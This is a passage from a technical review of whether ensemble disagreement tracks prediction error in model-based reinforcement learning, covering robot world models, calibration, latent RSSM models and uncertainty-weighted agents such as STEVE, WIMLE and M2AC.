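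Adding members to the ensemble doesn't reliably make disagreement track error better. The best number of members varied with the robot, the dataset and the disagreement measure, and a larger ensemble sometimes improved the rank correlation while reducing the Pearson correlation. Measures that take a maximum also need a new threshold when the ensemble grows. The standard deviation changed least with ensemble size.

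Lu and colleagues' search for good settings suggests that the scale of disagreement isn't stable, although they didn't measure coverage. They tuned an agent that subtracts a measure of uncertainty from its reward. On two Hopper datasets, the best settings they found used the ensemble standard deviation, with a weight of about 4.5 on one dataset and 37 on the other. These values are rough because the search tried each setting with only one random seed and also changed the rollout length and the number of ensemble members.

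### A robot model with the right order and the wrong size

The clearest evidence on size comes from a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a policy for it inside a model learned from a fixed dataset. They first called the system RWM-O and later renamed it RWM-U. It has five ensemble members, and the policy's reward at each imagined step is

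$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u,$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $u$ is the members' disagreement and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The method produced a walking policy that ran on the physical robot without training in a physics simulator.

Li and colleagues report that disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" as a rollout gets longer, and conclude that it can indicate when the policy should trust the model. Their evidence is a plot of the two quantities over time. They also found that results depended heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1.0 worked. At 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed on the real dynamics, often colliding or failing to walk. At 2.0 or above, the robot mostly stood still.

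This also shows how much the scale of the disagreement matters. Only the product $\lambda u$ affects the reward, so halving the disagreement $u$ has the same effect as halving the weight $\lambda$. If the disagreement had been half as large everywhere, a weight of 1.0 would have produced one of the failing policies. The designer can retune the weight, but this takes trials on the real dynamics.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the released model and code, along with models rebuilt from the papers' descriptions. The data are ten 20-second episodes of one robot walking with one gait, which Singh split into 20 non-overlapping 400-step trajectories. Singh compared the model's predictions with the recordings, so errors beyond the first step are cumulative.

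Over the first 100 steps, which is also the length of RWM-U's imagined rollouts, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with these errors. Part of that correlation could be matched by simply counting steps, because errors and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout. Singh therefore tested a step counter as well, and disagreement ranked the errors better at every length from eight steps on.

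A stronger baseline, which also needs no ensemble, is the distance the model predicts the robot's state will move in one step. Disagreement ranked errors better than this baseline on 70 shorter segments, with a correlation 0.28 higher. The planned test on whole trajectories was inconclusive because it had too few trajectories to reliably detect a difference of the size observed.

The ensemble's disagreement was far too small. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the members' predictions, compared with the 68% expected of a calibrated model. Singh identifies several causes.

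### Too little spread after one step

The disagreement was already too small at the first predicted step, before any error could accumulate. The released model's average error was 8.3 times its disagreement, and coverage was 16%.

Part of the reason may be that the members of RWM-U's ensemble each share 89% of their parameters. One recurrent network, the trunk, compresses the recent states and actions into a vector, and five small networks, the heads, each predict the next state from that vector. Sharing the trunk saves computation, but if the trunk discards a sign that a foot is slipping, none of the heads can recover it, and they may all predict that the foot holds.

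Singh also trained ensembles with and without a shared trunk. The third column compares the squared error after one step with the squared error that the spread implies, so a calibrated ensemble would score about 1. The last column gives one-sigma coverage at 100 steps when each member follows its own predictions instead of the ensemble's average:

| Ensemble of five | Trajectories | One-step error ratio | Coverage at 100 steps |
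|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | 20 | 174 | 33% |
| Rebuilt model, shared trunk | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Separately trained members | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |

Separate members came closest, but even their errors were larger than their spread implied. The small number of members doesn't fully explain this. As derived earlier, the squared error of an ideal five-member ensemble would average 1.5 times its disagreement, but Singh's confidence interval for the separate members starts at 1.6. The rest is probably shared error, which separate training doesn't remove.

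The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a trunk, because the separate members had 3.5 times as many parameters in total and saw the data in different orders. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the remaining improvement was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

A learned variance could have caught some of this shared error, but RWM-U's training prevents it. Li and colleagues state that the learned variance captures randomness in the environment effectively. Singh found that the released code draws a sample from each predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true state $y$. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average penalty is

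$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the environment is. In a test with known noise, this loss produced standard deviations 22 times too small, while the usual likelihood loss gave almost the right value. The policy never uses the learned variance, so the flaw affects the analysis of uncertainty and not the penalty itself.

### Spread that doesn't grow with the rollout

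Singh compared the recordings with forecasts from the released code, which averages the five members' predictions at each step and feeds the average back to every member. The members therefore start each step from the same history, so their disagreement reflects only that step.

In the earlier cart example, five members predict speeds between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. If the true speed is 1.2, then after one second the error of the mean is 0.2 metres and the spread is 0.07, so the error is about three times the spread. After ten seconds, the error is 2 metres. If the members restart each second from their average position, the spread is still 0.07 and the error is about 28 times the spread. If each member continues from its own predictions, the spread grows to 0.7 and the ratio stays at about three.

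Singh made this change to the released model, and coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. That is still less than half of the target, because the shortfall at the first step remains. The TS∞ version of PETS also avoids a shared history. A later version of the RWM-U paper claims that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons", but Singh's result contradicts this for forecasts that feed back the average. To generate imagined rollouts for policy training, the released code instead propagates one member's prediction in each simulated environment, a method Singh didn't test.

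A spread that doesn't accumulate over a rollout may still be a suitable penalty. RWM-U subtracts the penalty at every step, so the natural quantity to penalise is the new error made at that step. Measuring that error deep into a rollout would require replaying imagined states in a simulator, as Lu and colleagues did. Singh's comparison with recordings isolates the new error only at the first step.

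Singh's evidence also comes from only one robot, one gait and one dataset. Singh trained no policy, so how much the wrong scale would harm an agent is unknown. The released model's training data may also include some of the test episodes. In the rebuilt models, testing on training episodes made no clear difference after one step, but it made the spread look better at 100 steps. Li and colleagues claim that disagreement is a useful trust signal, not that it gives a calibrated interval, and Singh's results support their claim as far as ranking goes.

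### Rescaling the spread

The simplest correction is to multiply the spread by a constant, which a penalty weight does automatically, but no single constant corrects RWM-U's spread at every horizon. To reach 68% coverage, the released model's spread needs a multiplier of 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth. One-sigma coverage came within ten percentage points of the target at every horizon, but two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because the errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

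The example with two kinds of prediction shows how this can happen. Half of the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half 2.1, and a stated standard deviation of 1 covered 68% of all the errors. Twice the stated standard deviation covers all of the first half but only 66% of the second, or 83% overall. One multiplier can match the typical error and still understate the large errors, the ones an optimiser can exploit.

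The multipliers also transferred poorly. When Singh fitted them for models that hadn't seen the test episodes, coverage after 100 steps averaged 67%, close to the target. But only 72 of 180 individual checks were calibrated, so errors in opposite directions often cancelled in the average.

This procedure resembles conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees coverage on new cases without assuming a particular distribution of errors. The guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with those used for fitting, as if they had all been shuffled together. A policy trained inside the model breaks this assumption because it visits different states and may favour those where the model's error is large.

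### Recalibrating while the agent learns

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar correction to an agent that keeps collecting data. They define a model as calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A good model must also be sharp, meaning its predictions are as definite as possible, because a model could be calibrated just by giving every transition the same average probability.

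Their agent uses a PETS ensemble that draws each particle's next state from a normal distribution with the ensemble's overall mean and variance. After each trial, it does the following:

1. It divides all its data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. It trains the ensemble on the training set.
3. On the calibration set, it counts how often the real outcome falls below each percentile that the ensemble predicts.
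4. It fits a smooth curve that converts the stated percentiles into the observed frequencies, and applies the curve whenever it plans.

For example, if the outcome falls below the predicted 90th percentile only 70% of the time, the curve maps 0.9 to 0.7. The agent fits a separate curve for each coordinate of the state.

With this correction, the agent did at least as well as the uncorrected agent on three MuJoCo tasks, averaged over ten trials. The largest gain was on Half Cheetah, where it approached the best known return after about 180,000 real steps. Malik and colleagues report that it needed 50% fewer samples than the previous leading method. As in the original PETS paper, the curves show only the highest reward so far.

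On pole balancing, the corrected predictions had narrower intervals early in training and were better calibrated. The uncorrected ensemble was therefore too uncertain at first, whereas Singh's ensembles were too confident. An online agent can't assume that its ensemble's spread is always too small, or apply a correction from another task.

Malik and colleagues also prove that, in an environment with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the exact average value of a policy. But the proof requires the model to be calibrated on the states that this policy visits. A planner searches for new behaviour, and the calibration set contains only states that earlier behaviour reached.

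The correction also does little to separate good predictions from bad ones. For each coordinate, it uses the same curve in every state, so it can't widen the intervals only in unfamiliar states. It also corrects the whole predicted distribution, including the noise, so the gain doesn't show that disagreement itself became more accurate. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the wrong probabilities can still be effective if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

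### What changes when data keeps arriving

The results from Lu et al., Benechehab et al., Li et al. and Singh all come from models trained on fixed datasets. Malik et al. tested an online agent but didn't measure how well disagreement ranked its model's errors. Abbas et al. measured this online, with very small networks, and found that the correlation between disagreement and error weakened as the agent learned.

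The fall from 0.82 to 0.61 on Half Cheetah may be larger than it would be for an online agent between model updates. Lu and colleagues trained their policies for 500 iterations against a fixed model, which left plenty of time for the policies to exploit its errors. An online agent such as MBPO retrains its model regularly, so its policy has less time to exploit each version.

A fixed threshold or penalty weight is harder to justify online, because new data reduces disagreement but may not remove errors that the ensemble members share. Malik and colleagues refit the correction after every trial, which addresses this problem in the states the agent visits.

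An online agent can also test its own ensemble without extra interaction with the environment. It records the members' predictions before each real step and compares them with the outcome afterwards, which gives a measure of disagreement and error on data the model hasn't yet trained on. With model predictive control, however, the agent carries out only the first action of each plan, so it never checks most of the imagined steps that made the plan look good. And if it avoids states where the members disagree, it never learns whether the predictions there were wrong. In simulation, an experimenter could check both kinds of untested prediction by saving the model and policy throughout training and replaying their imagined steps in the simulator.

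## Does disagreement track error in models that predict in a latent space?

When an agent learns from camera images, its dynamics model usually predicts a latent state, a compact description of the scene that the agent learns, rather than the pixels of the next image. Ensemble disagreement can show that a single imagined step is unfamiliar, but it can stay low through a long rollout that no longer matches what the real robot would do.

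### The recurrent state space model

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state space model (RSSM) as part of PlaNet, an agent that plans from images. The Dreamer agents later trained their policies on trajectories predicted by the RSSM.

The latent state has two parts. The recurrent state $h_t$ is a vector that a neural network $f$ computes from the previous latent state and action, with no randomness:

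$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The deterministic state $h_t$ can carry information across many steps, which the agent needs when, for example, a cart rolls out of the camera's view. The stochastic state $z_t$ is sampled at random and represents what $h_t$ does not determine. Hafner and colleagues found that planning needed both parts.

The agent can obtain $z_t$ with or without a new image $o_t$:

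$$\underbrace{z_t \sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)}_{\text{with a new image}} \qquad \underbrace{z_t \sim p(z_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{without one}}$$

The encoder $q$ uses the image, so its estimate of $z_t$, called the posterior, reflects what happened in the real environment. The transition model $p$ estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, and this estimate is called the prior. During imagination there are no new images, so the agent draws $z_t$ from the prior, feeds it back into $f$, and repeats. Another network predicts the reward from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

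Training draws $z_t$ from the encoder and minimises

$$-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big].$$

The reconstruction terms make the latent state informative enough to recover the image and the reward. The KL term brings the prior close to the posterior, but it trains the prior only on one-step predictions, because each prediction starts from a latent state that the encoder has just corrected with a real image. Hafner and colleagues point out that when a model has limited capacity, the best one-step predictor generally isn't the best predictor over many steps.

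### What the ensemble members agree about

Ensemble members that model physical state predict measured quantities, such as joint angles, while the members of a latent model predict a vector that another part of the agent produces. If that vector is incomplete, the members can all predict it perfectly and still fail to predict what happens in the environment.

No member can recover a detail that the encoder drops, as with the shared trunk in RWM-U. The KL term can encourage the encoder to drop details that are hard to predict, because dropping them lowers the term. The reconstruction terms counteract this, but only weakly if the detail covers just a few pixels.

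Ensemble members may also predict a target that doesn't depend on the newest observation. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five separate networks to predict the RSSM's next recurrent state. The RSSM computes that state with a function $f$ of the previous latent state and action, before the next image arrives. The five networks therefore learn to imitate $f$, and their agreement doesn't show that $f$ is right. Their disagreement can still reveal unfamiliar inputs, because they learned to imitate $f$ only on latent states and actions from the agent's experience.

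A wrong prediction can also lead to a familiar state. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the car drives into that region in imagination, the model predicts that it jumps to a safe place. The ensemble members may disagree about the jump, but one step later the latent state describes a car in a safe place, so they agree again. Seo and colleagues therefore measure disagreement about each transition, given the latent state and the action, rather than relying on whether the predicted state looks familiar.

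### Fifty imagined steps on four tasks

Berger and colleagues trained RSSM agents online on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run. They did five training runs per task, each a million environment steps long. They tested the original RSSM, whose stochastic state has a normal distribution, and the newer Dreamer version, which uses discrete categories. They measured disagreement with the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence.

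To measure true error, they added a decoder that converts the latent state into the robot's physical state. The trained policy acted inside the world model for 50 steps. The simulator then ran the same actions from the same starting physical state, and the error was the average distance between the predicted and true body positions. This measures the error accumulated over the rollout, not the new error at each step.

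Berger and colleagues chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement from each training run as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. They ran ten rollouts from each. In a control condition, the encoder corrected the latent state with a real image before every one-step prediction.

Without new images, prediction error grew after both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low after familiar starts. After unfamiliar starts, it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. In the control condition, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and those from unfamiliar starts began with large errors that shrank as images arrived. Both versions of the RSSM behaved similarly.

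A separate test used 1,000 random starts per training run. The predicted rewards were systematically higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. In the control condition, the predicted rewards were accurate.

Some of the measured error could come from the decoder, which trains on latent states that the encoder has corrected and may be inaccurate on states that have drifted during imagined rollouts. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) shows a way to check this. It compares the imagined latent state directly with the one the encoder infers from the true state, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between unrelated states. But the decoder probably doesn't explain most of the error in *Biased Dreams*, because it worked well on one-step predictions from familiar starting states.

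### Attraction to familiar latent states

Berger and colleagues propose that the RSSM draws imagined rollouts towards latent states that its training data covered well. Suppose a running robot flips onto its back. The imagined rollout soon returns to running, and the ensemble members agree because they trained on plenty of running. The real robot stays on its back, so the error is large. The imagined reward is also too high, because the states in a trained policy's data are mostly successful ones.

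This would explain all three results, but the direct evidence for it is a set of plots. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew the average direction of movement at each point. A rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow, while a rollout from a state-based ensemble became unstable. They describe these patterns as observations, not definitive findings.

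A two-dimensional plot can miss departures in every other dimension. The comparison between model types is also only qualitative. The state-based example came from a different simulated cheetah task, and it isn't typical, because Berger and colleagues chose it for having the highest average disagreement over the whole rollout. State-based models can recover too, as in Lu and colleagues' rollouts, where errors tended to spike and then fall. *Biased Dreams* reports average curves instead of correlations, so its results can't be compared directly with the rank correlation of 0.90 that Singh found for a state-based model.

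The cause of the attraction is unknown. Berger and colleagues suspect that it comes from how the RSSM learns its latent space, but they didn't test this. *SmallWorlds* (2025) suggests a related possibility. Over longer rollouts, the error of one of its four models grew exponentially, while the total error of the other three changed much less. One explanation it offers is that these three gradually lose information about the particular rollout and rely on the general dynamics they have learned. A model that has lost this information would tend to predict typical states, which are also familiar ones.

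Imagined rollouts don't always return to familiar states. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), Wen, Xu and colleagues ran 48 imagined rollouts of DreamerV3 on a walking task, using random actions for 40 steps. The rollouts left the region the agent had visited and ended up twice as far from their neighbours as any state the agent had experienced. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) reports that LeWM, which makes a single prediction for each step, drifted further from its training states over long rollouts than another such model.

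The policy may cause part of the attraction. In *Biased Dreams*, a trained policy chose each action from the current imagined state, and a good running policy steers a stumbling robot back to running even in a perfect model. Random actions don't do this. An experimenter could separate the policy's effect from the model's by repeating the test with action sequences that don't depend on the imagined state.

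### Selected starts and replayed actions

The fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starts is weaker evidence of attraction than it seems, because Berger and colleagues chose those starts for their high disagreement. If every step of the collected rollouts was a candidate, they chose ten starts from about 100,000 states. Disagreement that extreme usually reflects chance as well as real unfamiliarity, and chance differences between the five networks' predictions won't all persist at the next step. Disagreement would therefore tend to fall even without attraction, through regression to the mean, an effect that resembles the optimizer's curse.

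If most states have low disagreement and a few have very high disagreement, regression to the mean alone could bring disagreement at the selected starting states close to its level in familiar states. An experimenter could reduce the problem by selecting starting states with one ensemble and measuring disagreement with another. A better test would put the robot in unusual postures chosen without an ensemble.

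Regression to the mean can't explain the result from familiar starts. Berger and colleagues chose those starts for their low disagreement, so regression would raise disagreement, but it stayed low while the error grew. Regression also doesn't explain why error kept growing from unfamiliar starts after disagreement had fallen.

The reward result has a different problem. The policy chooses its actions in response to the imagined robot, but the simulator replays them without letting the policy respond to the real one. Suppose a robot's lean grows by 10% at each step unless the policy corrects it, and the model's errors in predicting the lean are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. If the policy cancels the lean it observes at each step, the imagined robot stays within a few tenths of a degree of upright. But when the simulator replays the same actions, the real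 robot's lean has a standard deviation of about 26 degrees after 50 steps, because the actions correct leans that only the imagined robot had.

The imagined reward would then be too high even though the model's one-step errors are unbiased. If the policy could observe the real robot, it would keep that robot upright too. The control condition doesn't rule this out, because the policy in that condition responds to images from the real environment.

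Evidence from a driving agent fits this explanation. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) fed the actions from 512 recorded drives into a latent model, starting from the same states. These actions responded to the real car's position, so they corrected the real car's course but not the imagined car's. The model predicted extreme negative rewards, such as those for collisions, more often than they actually occurred. In each test, the trajectory without feedback did worse, although the models' biases may also have contributed.

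*Biased Dreams* shows that imagined rewards exceed what the same actions would earn in the simulator, but not how far they exceed the policy's real return. The effect on training may also be smaller than a 50-step test suggests because, according to Wen and colleagues, DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps.

The best-supported finding is that disagreement can stay low throughout a rollout that drifts away from the real environment. An agent could record the highest disagreement so far, so that an early rise still counts as a warning later, but this wouldn't help with rollouts from familiar starting states, where disagreement never rises.

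It is less clear how well disagreement detects a single bad step. In the control condition, predictions from high-disagreement starts began with larger physical errors. But when Wen and colleagues replaced a model's imagined actions with random ones, the disagreement between five prediction networks in DreamerV3 was only 0.91 to 1.04 times its normal value, depending on the task. In OC-STORM, another latent world model, disagreement rose to 4.18 times normal on a walking task but fell slightly on a pendulum task. Wen and colleagues were comparing disagreement with their own method, and their test measured its response to random actions, not its correlation with error.

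### Ranking errors over five steps

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* tests whether disagreement identifies the cases where a latent model's prediction is worst. It runs the same actions in the model and the environment for five steps, then compares the outcomes. The three types of model learn in different ways:

- PreJEPA uses an image encoder that another project trained and that stays fixed. Five networks with different initial weights learn to predict the encoder's output.
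- TD-MPC2 learns its latent model partly from the rewards and values of the task.
- LeWorldModel learns from video without any information about the task.

The last column of the table gives the share of pairs that disagreement orders correctly, calculated from each correlation with the same normal approximation as before.

| Model and actions | Rank correlation with error | Pairs in the right order |
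|---|---|---|
| PreJEPA, actions like the task policy's | 0.678 | 74% |
| PreJEPA, random actions | 0.027 | 51% |
| TD-MPC2, mixed test set | 0.776 | 79% |
| LeWorldModel, another mixed test set | 0.417 | 64% |

With random actions, PreJEPA's disagreement predicted its error hardly better than chance, and the 95% interval for the correlation between the two included zero. A follow-up test varied the starting states and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either became less like those the policy produced.

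These numbers don't show that disagreement works best in TD-MPC2. The tests of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel pooled starts and actions at different distances from normal behaviour. Disagreement can score well on such a mixture by separating easy groups from hard ones, even if it ranks cases poorly within each group.

PreJEPA's error is also measured between latent features, not physical quantities. On a simulated cheetah, the PreJEPA networks' predictions explained at most 6% of the variation in how a change in the actions affected the robot's speed, while a linear readout of the real outcome's features explained about 39%. Disagreement can therefore rank a model's latent errors fairly well even when the model poorly predicts the quantity that the task rewards.

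An error measure that covers all the features can make a model look accurate even when it predicts speed badly. LeWorldModel's predicted feature changes pointed in roughly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, but the part of the change that represented speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

### Why adding distance from the data didn't help

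Since disagreement ranked errors poorly in unfamiliar situations, an obvious remedy is to add a term for distance from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* gave disagreement and distance equal weight, which improved PreJEPA's rank correlation by 0.024. It then applied the same formula to the other models without adjusting it:

| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
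| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Equal mix | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The mix was slightly worse than disagreement alone in both cases. A simple formula shows why a weaker signal can do this. Let $r_u$ and $r_d$ be the correlations of disagreement and distance with error, and let $c$ be their correlation with each other. If both scores have the same spread, their average has a correlation with error of

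$$\frac{r_u+r_d}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}}.$$

We can estimate roughly when the mix beats disagreement alone by treating the rank correlations as ordinary ones. For TD-MPC2, $c$ must be below about 0.40, so distance has to add enough information that disagreement lacks. For LeWorldModel, $c$ must be below about -0.11, so distance would have to fall as disagreement rises. This is unlikely, because both usually rise in unfamiliar situations.

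Distance is a weak signal partly because a model can predict accurately far from its data and badly close to it, as Lu and colleagues found with Hopper. Giving distance less weight might still help, since the transfer tests rule out only this fixed formula on one task. The best weight probably differs between models.

### How both results can be true

The two papers measured different things:

| | Berger and colleagues | *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* |
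|---|---|---|
| Models | Two versions of the RSSM | PreJEPA, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel |
| Rollout length | 50 steps | 5 steps |
| Actions | A policy responds to imagined states | The model and the environment receive the same preset actions |
| Error | Drift in decoded body positions | Error in the predicted outcome, measured in latent features for PreJEPA |
| Comparison | Average disagreement and error over time | Ranking of individual cases |

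The difference in the last row would be enough to produce both results, even in the same model. Suppose three rollouts have disagreements of 4, 5 and 6 at the first step, with errors of 1, 2 and 3. By step 50, their disagreements have fallen to 1, 2 and 3, while errors have risen to 4, 5 and 6. At each of these steps, ranking the rollouts by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, but the rank correlation over all six cases is -0.54.

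An agent could then use disagreement to compare plans at the same step, but it couldn't use a fixed threshold to decide how many steps to trust. This is only a possibility for the RSSM, because *The Intervention Gap* didn't test disagreement in an RSSM and *Biased Dreams* didn't report rankings.

*The Intervention Gap* also found only partial support for the attraction hypothesis. PreJEPA's predictions varied less than the real outcomes and moved towards its training data, but the paper's planned test didn't confirm the full attraction pattern.

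The failure with random actions matters most for agents that plan. Like PETS, PlaNet plans with CEM, so it starts each search with random action sequences. If disagreement in PlaNet's model behaved as it did in PreJEPA, it would be least informative at the start of the search, when the planner selects which kinds of plan to pursue.

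## How do later agents decide when to trust the model?

MBPO gives every imagined transition the same weight and fixes its rollout lengths in advance. Later online agents use disagreement to decide how much of their imagined experience to trust. Some give uncertain predictions less weight, some discard them, and some end the rollout when disagreement gets too high. One of these rules only needs disagreement to rank the predictions correctly, while the others also need its size to be roughly right, at least in relative terms.

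### Giving uncertain predictions less weight

Buckman, Hafner and colleagues introduced STEVE in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (2018). STEVE uses its model only to compute better training targets for the value function. The usual target is the real reward plus the discounted value estimate at the next state. The agent can also run the model for $h$ steps from that next state, add up the predicted rewards, and use the value estimate only at the final state. This gives one candidate target for each rollout length from 0 to $H$. Targets from longer rollouts depend more on the model and less on the value function.

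The choice of length matters for both learning speed and final accuracy, as *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion* (2019) points out. STEVE avoids choosing one. It trains ensembles of dynamics models, reward predictors and value functions, which produce many versions of each candidate. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) writes the final target as an average weighted by inverse variance:

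$$T=\frac{\sum_{h=0}^{H}\mu_h/\sigma_h^2}{\sum_{h=0}^{H}1/\sigma_h^2},$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h^2$ are the mean and variance of the versions for length $h$. No one has to set a threshold. If the model's predictions vary too much, the weights on the longer rollouts go to almost zero and the agent learns as if it had no model.

Suppose STEVE combines only two candidate targets. The target with no imagined steps has a variance of 4, all from the value functions. The three-step target has a variance of 16, with 15 from the dynamics models and 1 from the value functions. Their weights are 80% and 20%. If every variance is 100 times too small, the weights stay the same because the factor cancels. But if only the dynamics part is 100 times too small, the three-step variance falls to 1.15 and its weight rises to 78%. STEVE therefore needs the variances to have the right relative sizes. It would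 also rely too much on long rollouts if the spread underestimated the error more with each step, as it did in Singh's tests of a robot model.

Inverse-variance weights give the most precise average when the candidates are unbiased and their errors are independent. STEVE's candidates share value functions and imagined steps, so their errors aren't independent, and any error common to all the dynamics models biases the candidates.

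STEVE's gains were largest on complex tasks such as RoboschoolHumanoidFlagrun and BipedalWalkerHardcore, where no other algorithm in the comparison learned much within 5 million frames. STEVE predates MBPO, but Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, tested both on MuJoCo tasks with maximum rollout lengths of 1, 4, 7 and 10. MBPO seemed better when each agent used its best length, and STEVE was better with long rollouts. Pan and colleagues think the weighting is the likely reason, but the two agents also use different model-free learners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

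*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni et al., 2026) weights individual imagined transitions. Its agent has seven dynamics models, each of which takes a random vector $z$ as an extra input. This lets a model predict several distinct outcomes for the same state and action, such as a foot catching a step or missing it. A single normal distribution would centre its prediction between those outcomes. For each recorded transition, training draws a few random vectors, finds the one whose prediction is closest to the real outcome, and adjusts the model to bring that prediction closer.

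The uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the predictions over all seven models and four random vectors, averaged over the reward and the coordinates of the state. Each imagined transition then gets the weight

$$w(s,a)=\frac{1}{\sigma(s,a)+1},$$

which multiplies its squared error in the value function's training loss. Real transitions have a weight of 1.

Because of the 1 in the denominator, this rule depends on disagreement having the right absolute size. A transition with $\sigma=1$ has a weight of 0.5, but an estimate of $\sigma$ ten times too small would raise that to 0.91. The weights also vary much less than $1/\sigma^2$, which Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove is the best weight for a linear value function whose targets have independent, unbiased noise. Weighting by $1/\sigma^2$ would give a transition with $\sigma=0.1$ a hundred times the weight of one with $\sigma=1$,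 while their rule gives it only 1.8 times the weight. This smaller range limits both the benefit of good uncertainty estimates and the damage from bad ones.

Another proof shows that positive weights don't change the value function that training aims for. It assumes that the weight depends only on the state and action, and that all targets come from the same source, but WIMLE mixes targets from real and imagined transitions. Suppose that for one state and action, the agent has equal numbers of real transitions with a target of 10 and imagined ones with a target of 20. Without weights, the value function learns 15. With a weight of 0.5 on the imagined transitions, it learns 13.3, which is closer to the real target. Weighting therefore helps most where the agent has real transitions to offset the model's errors. If it has none for that state and action, a flexible value function can still learn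 20, however small the weight.

WIMLE did well on 40 simulated control tasks. On the seven Dog and Humanoid tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, it scored 0.80 out of 1 after 500,000 steps, against 0.60 for the best competitor. Aghabozorgi and colleagues didn't run MBPO itself, but two experiments on the Humanoid-run task come close:

- **All weights set to 1.** Over five runs, the agent learned more slowly, and early in training it could do worse than the same agent with no model at all.
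- **Gaussian networks like MBPO's, with the weights kept.** The agent did significantly worse than with the original networks, so the weights explain only part of WIMLE's performance.

The first experiment is direct evidence that the weights help, but setting them all to 1 also makes imagined data count for more overall. Shuffling the weights among the imagined transitions would show whether it matters which ones get the low weights.

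### Keeping the most certain transitions

M2AC, the agent from the paper by Pan and colleagues, discards uncertain transitions. At each imagined step, it picks a random member $k$ to predict the next state and reward, then compares that member's prediction with the others':

$$u_k(s,a)=\mathrm{KL}\big[p_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p_{-k}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big].$$

Here $p_k$ is the chosen member's predicted distribution, and $p_{-k}$ is a single normal distribution with the mean and total variance of the other members' predictions. The agent ranks the batch by this one-versus-rest score and keeps a fixed fraction with the lowest scores.

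For one-step rollouts, the share is a half. For longer ones, it falls with each step $h$, starting from $h=0$:

$$w_h=\frac{H_{\max}-h}{2(H_{\max}+1)}.$$

With ten-step rollouts, the agent keeps 45% of the transitions at the first step and 5% at the last, or 25% on average.

A bound motivates this rule. It limits how far the policy's real value can fall below its value in rollouts that use the model only where the mask allows:

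$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t w(t).$$

$\varepsilon$ is the largest model error among the transitions that pass the mask, and $w(t)$ is the probability that the rollout still uses the model at step $t$. The agent can't measure $\varepsilon$, so Pan and colleagues control the share of transitions that pass instead. This does not bound $\varepsilon$, because when the model is inaccurate across a whole batch, even the best half of the transitions can have large errors.

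The mask uses only the ranking of the error estimates $u_k$. But M2AC also subtracts $0.001\,u_k$ from the reward of each transition it keeps, so the size of the estimates matters too. On a noisy version of Half Cheetah, a coefficient of 0.001 worked better than either 0 or 0.01.

By default, a rollout continues after the agent rejects a step, and the agent can still accept later ones. Continuing worked better than ending the rollout, and Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied training data. The result also fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that errors tend to spike and then fall. The value function learns from single transitions, so a later transition can be useful even if the real robot would never have reached the state where it starts.

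With one-step rollouts, M2AC performed about as well as MBPO on four MuJoCo tasks, over seven runs per task. With longer rollouts, MBPO's returns dropped quickly, while M2AC's could improve. The difference was also large in tests that added random noise to the robot's actions, and MBPO hardly learned anything on the noisy versions of Walker2d. These tests used 25,000 real steps on Half Cheetah and 50,000 on Walker2d, with ten runs each.

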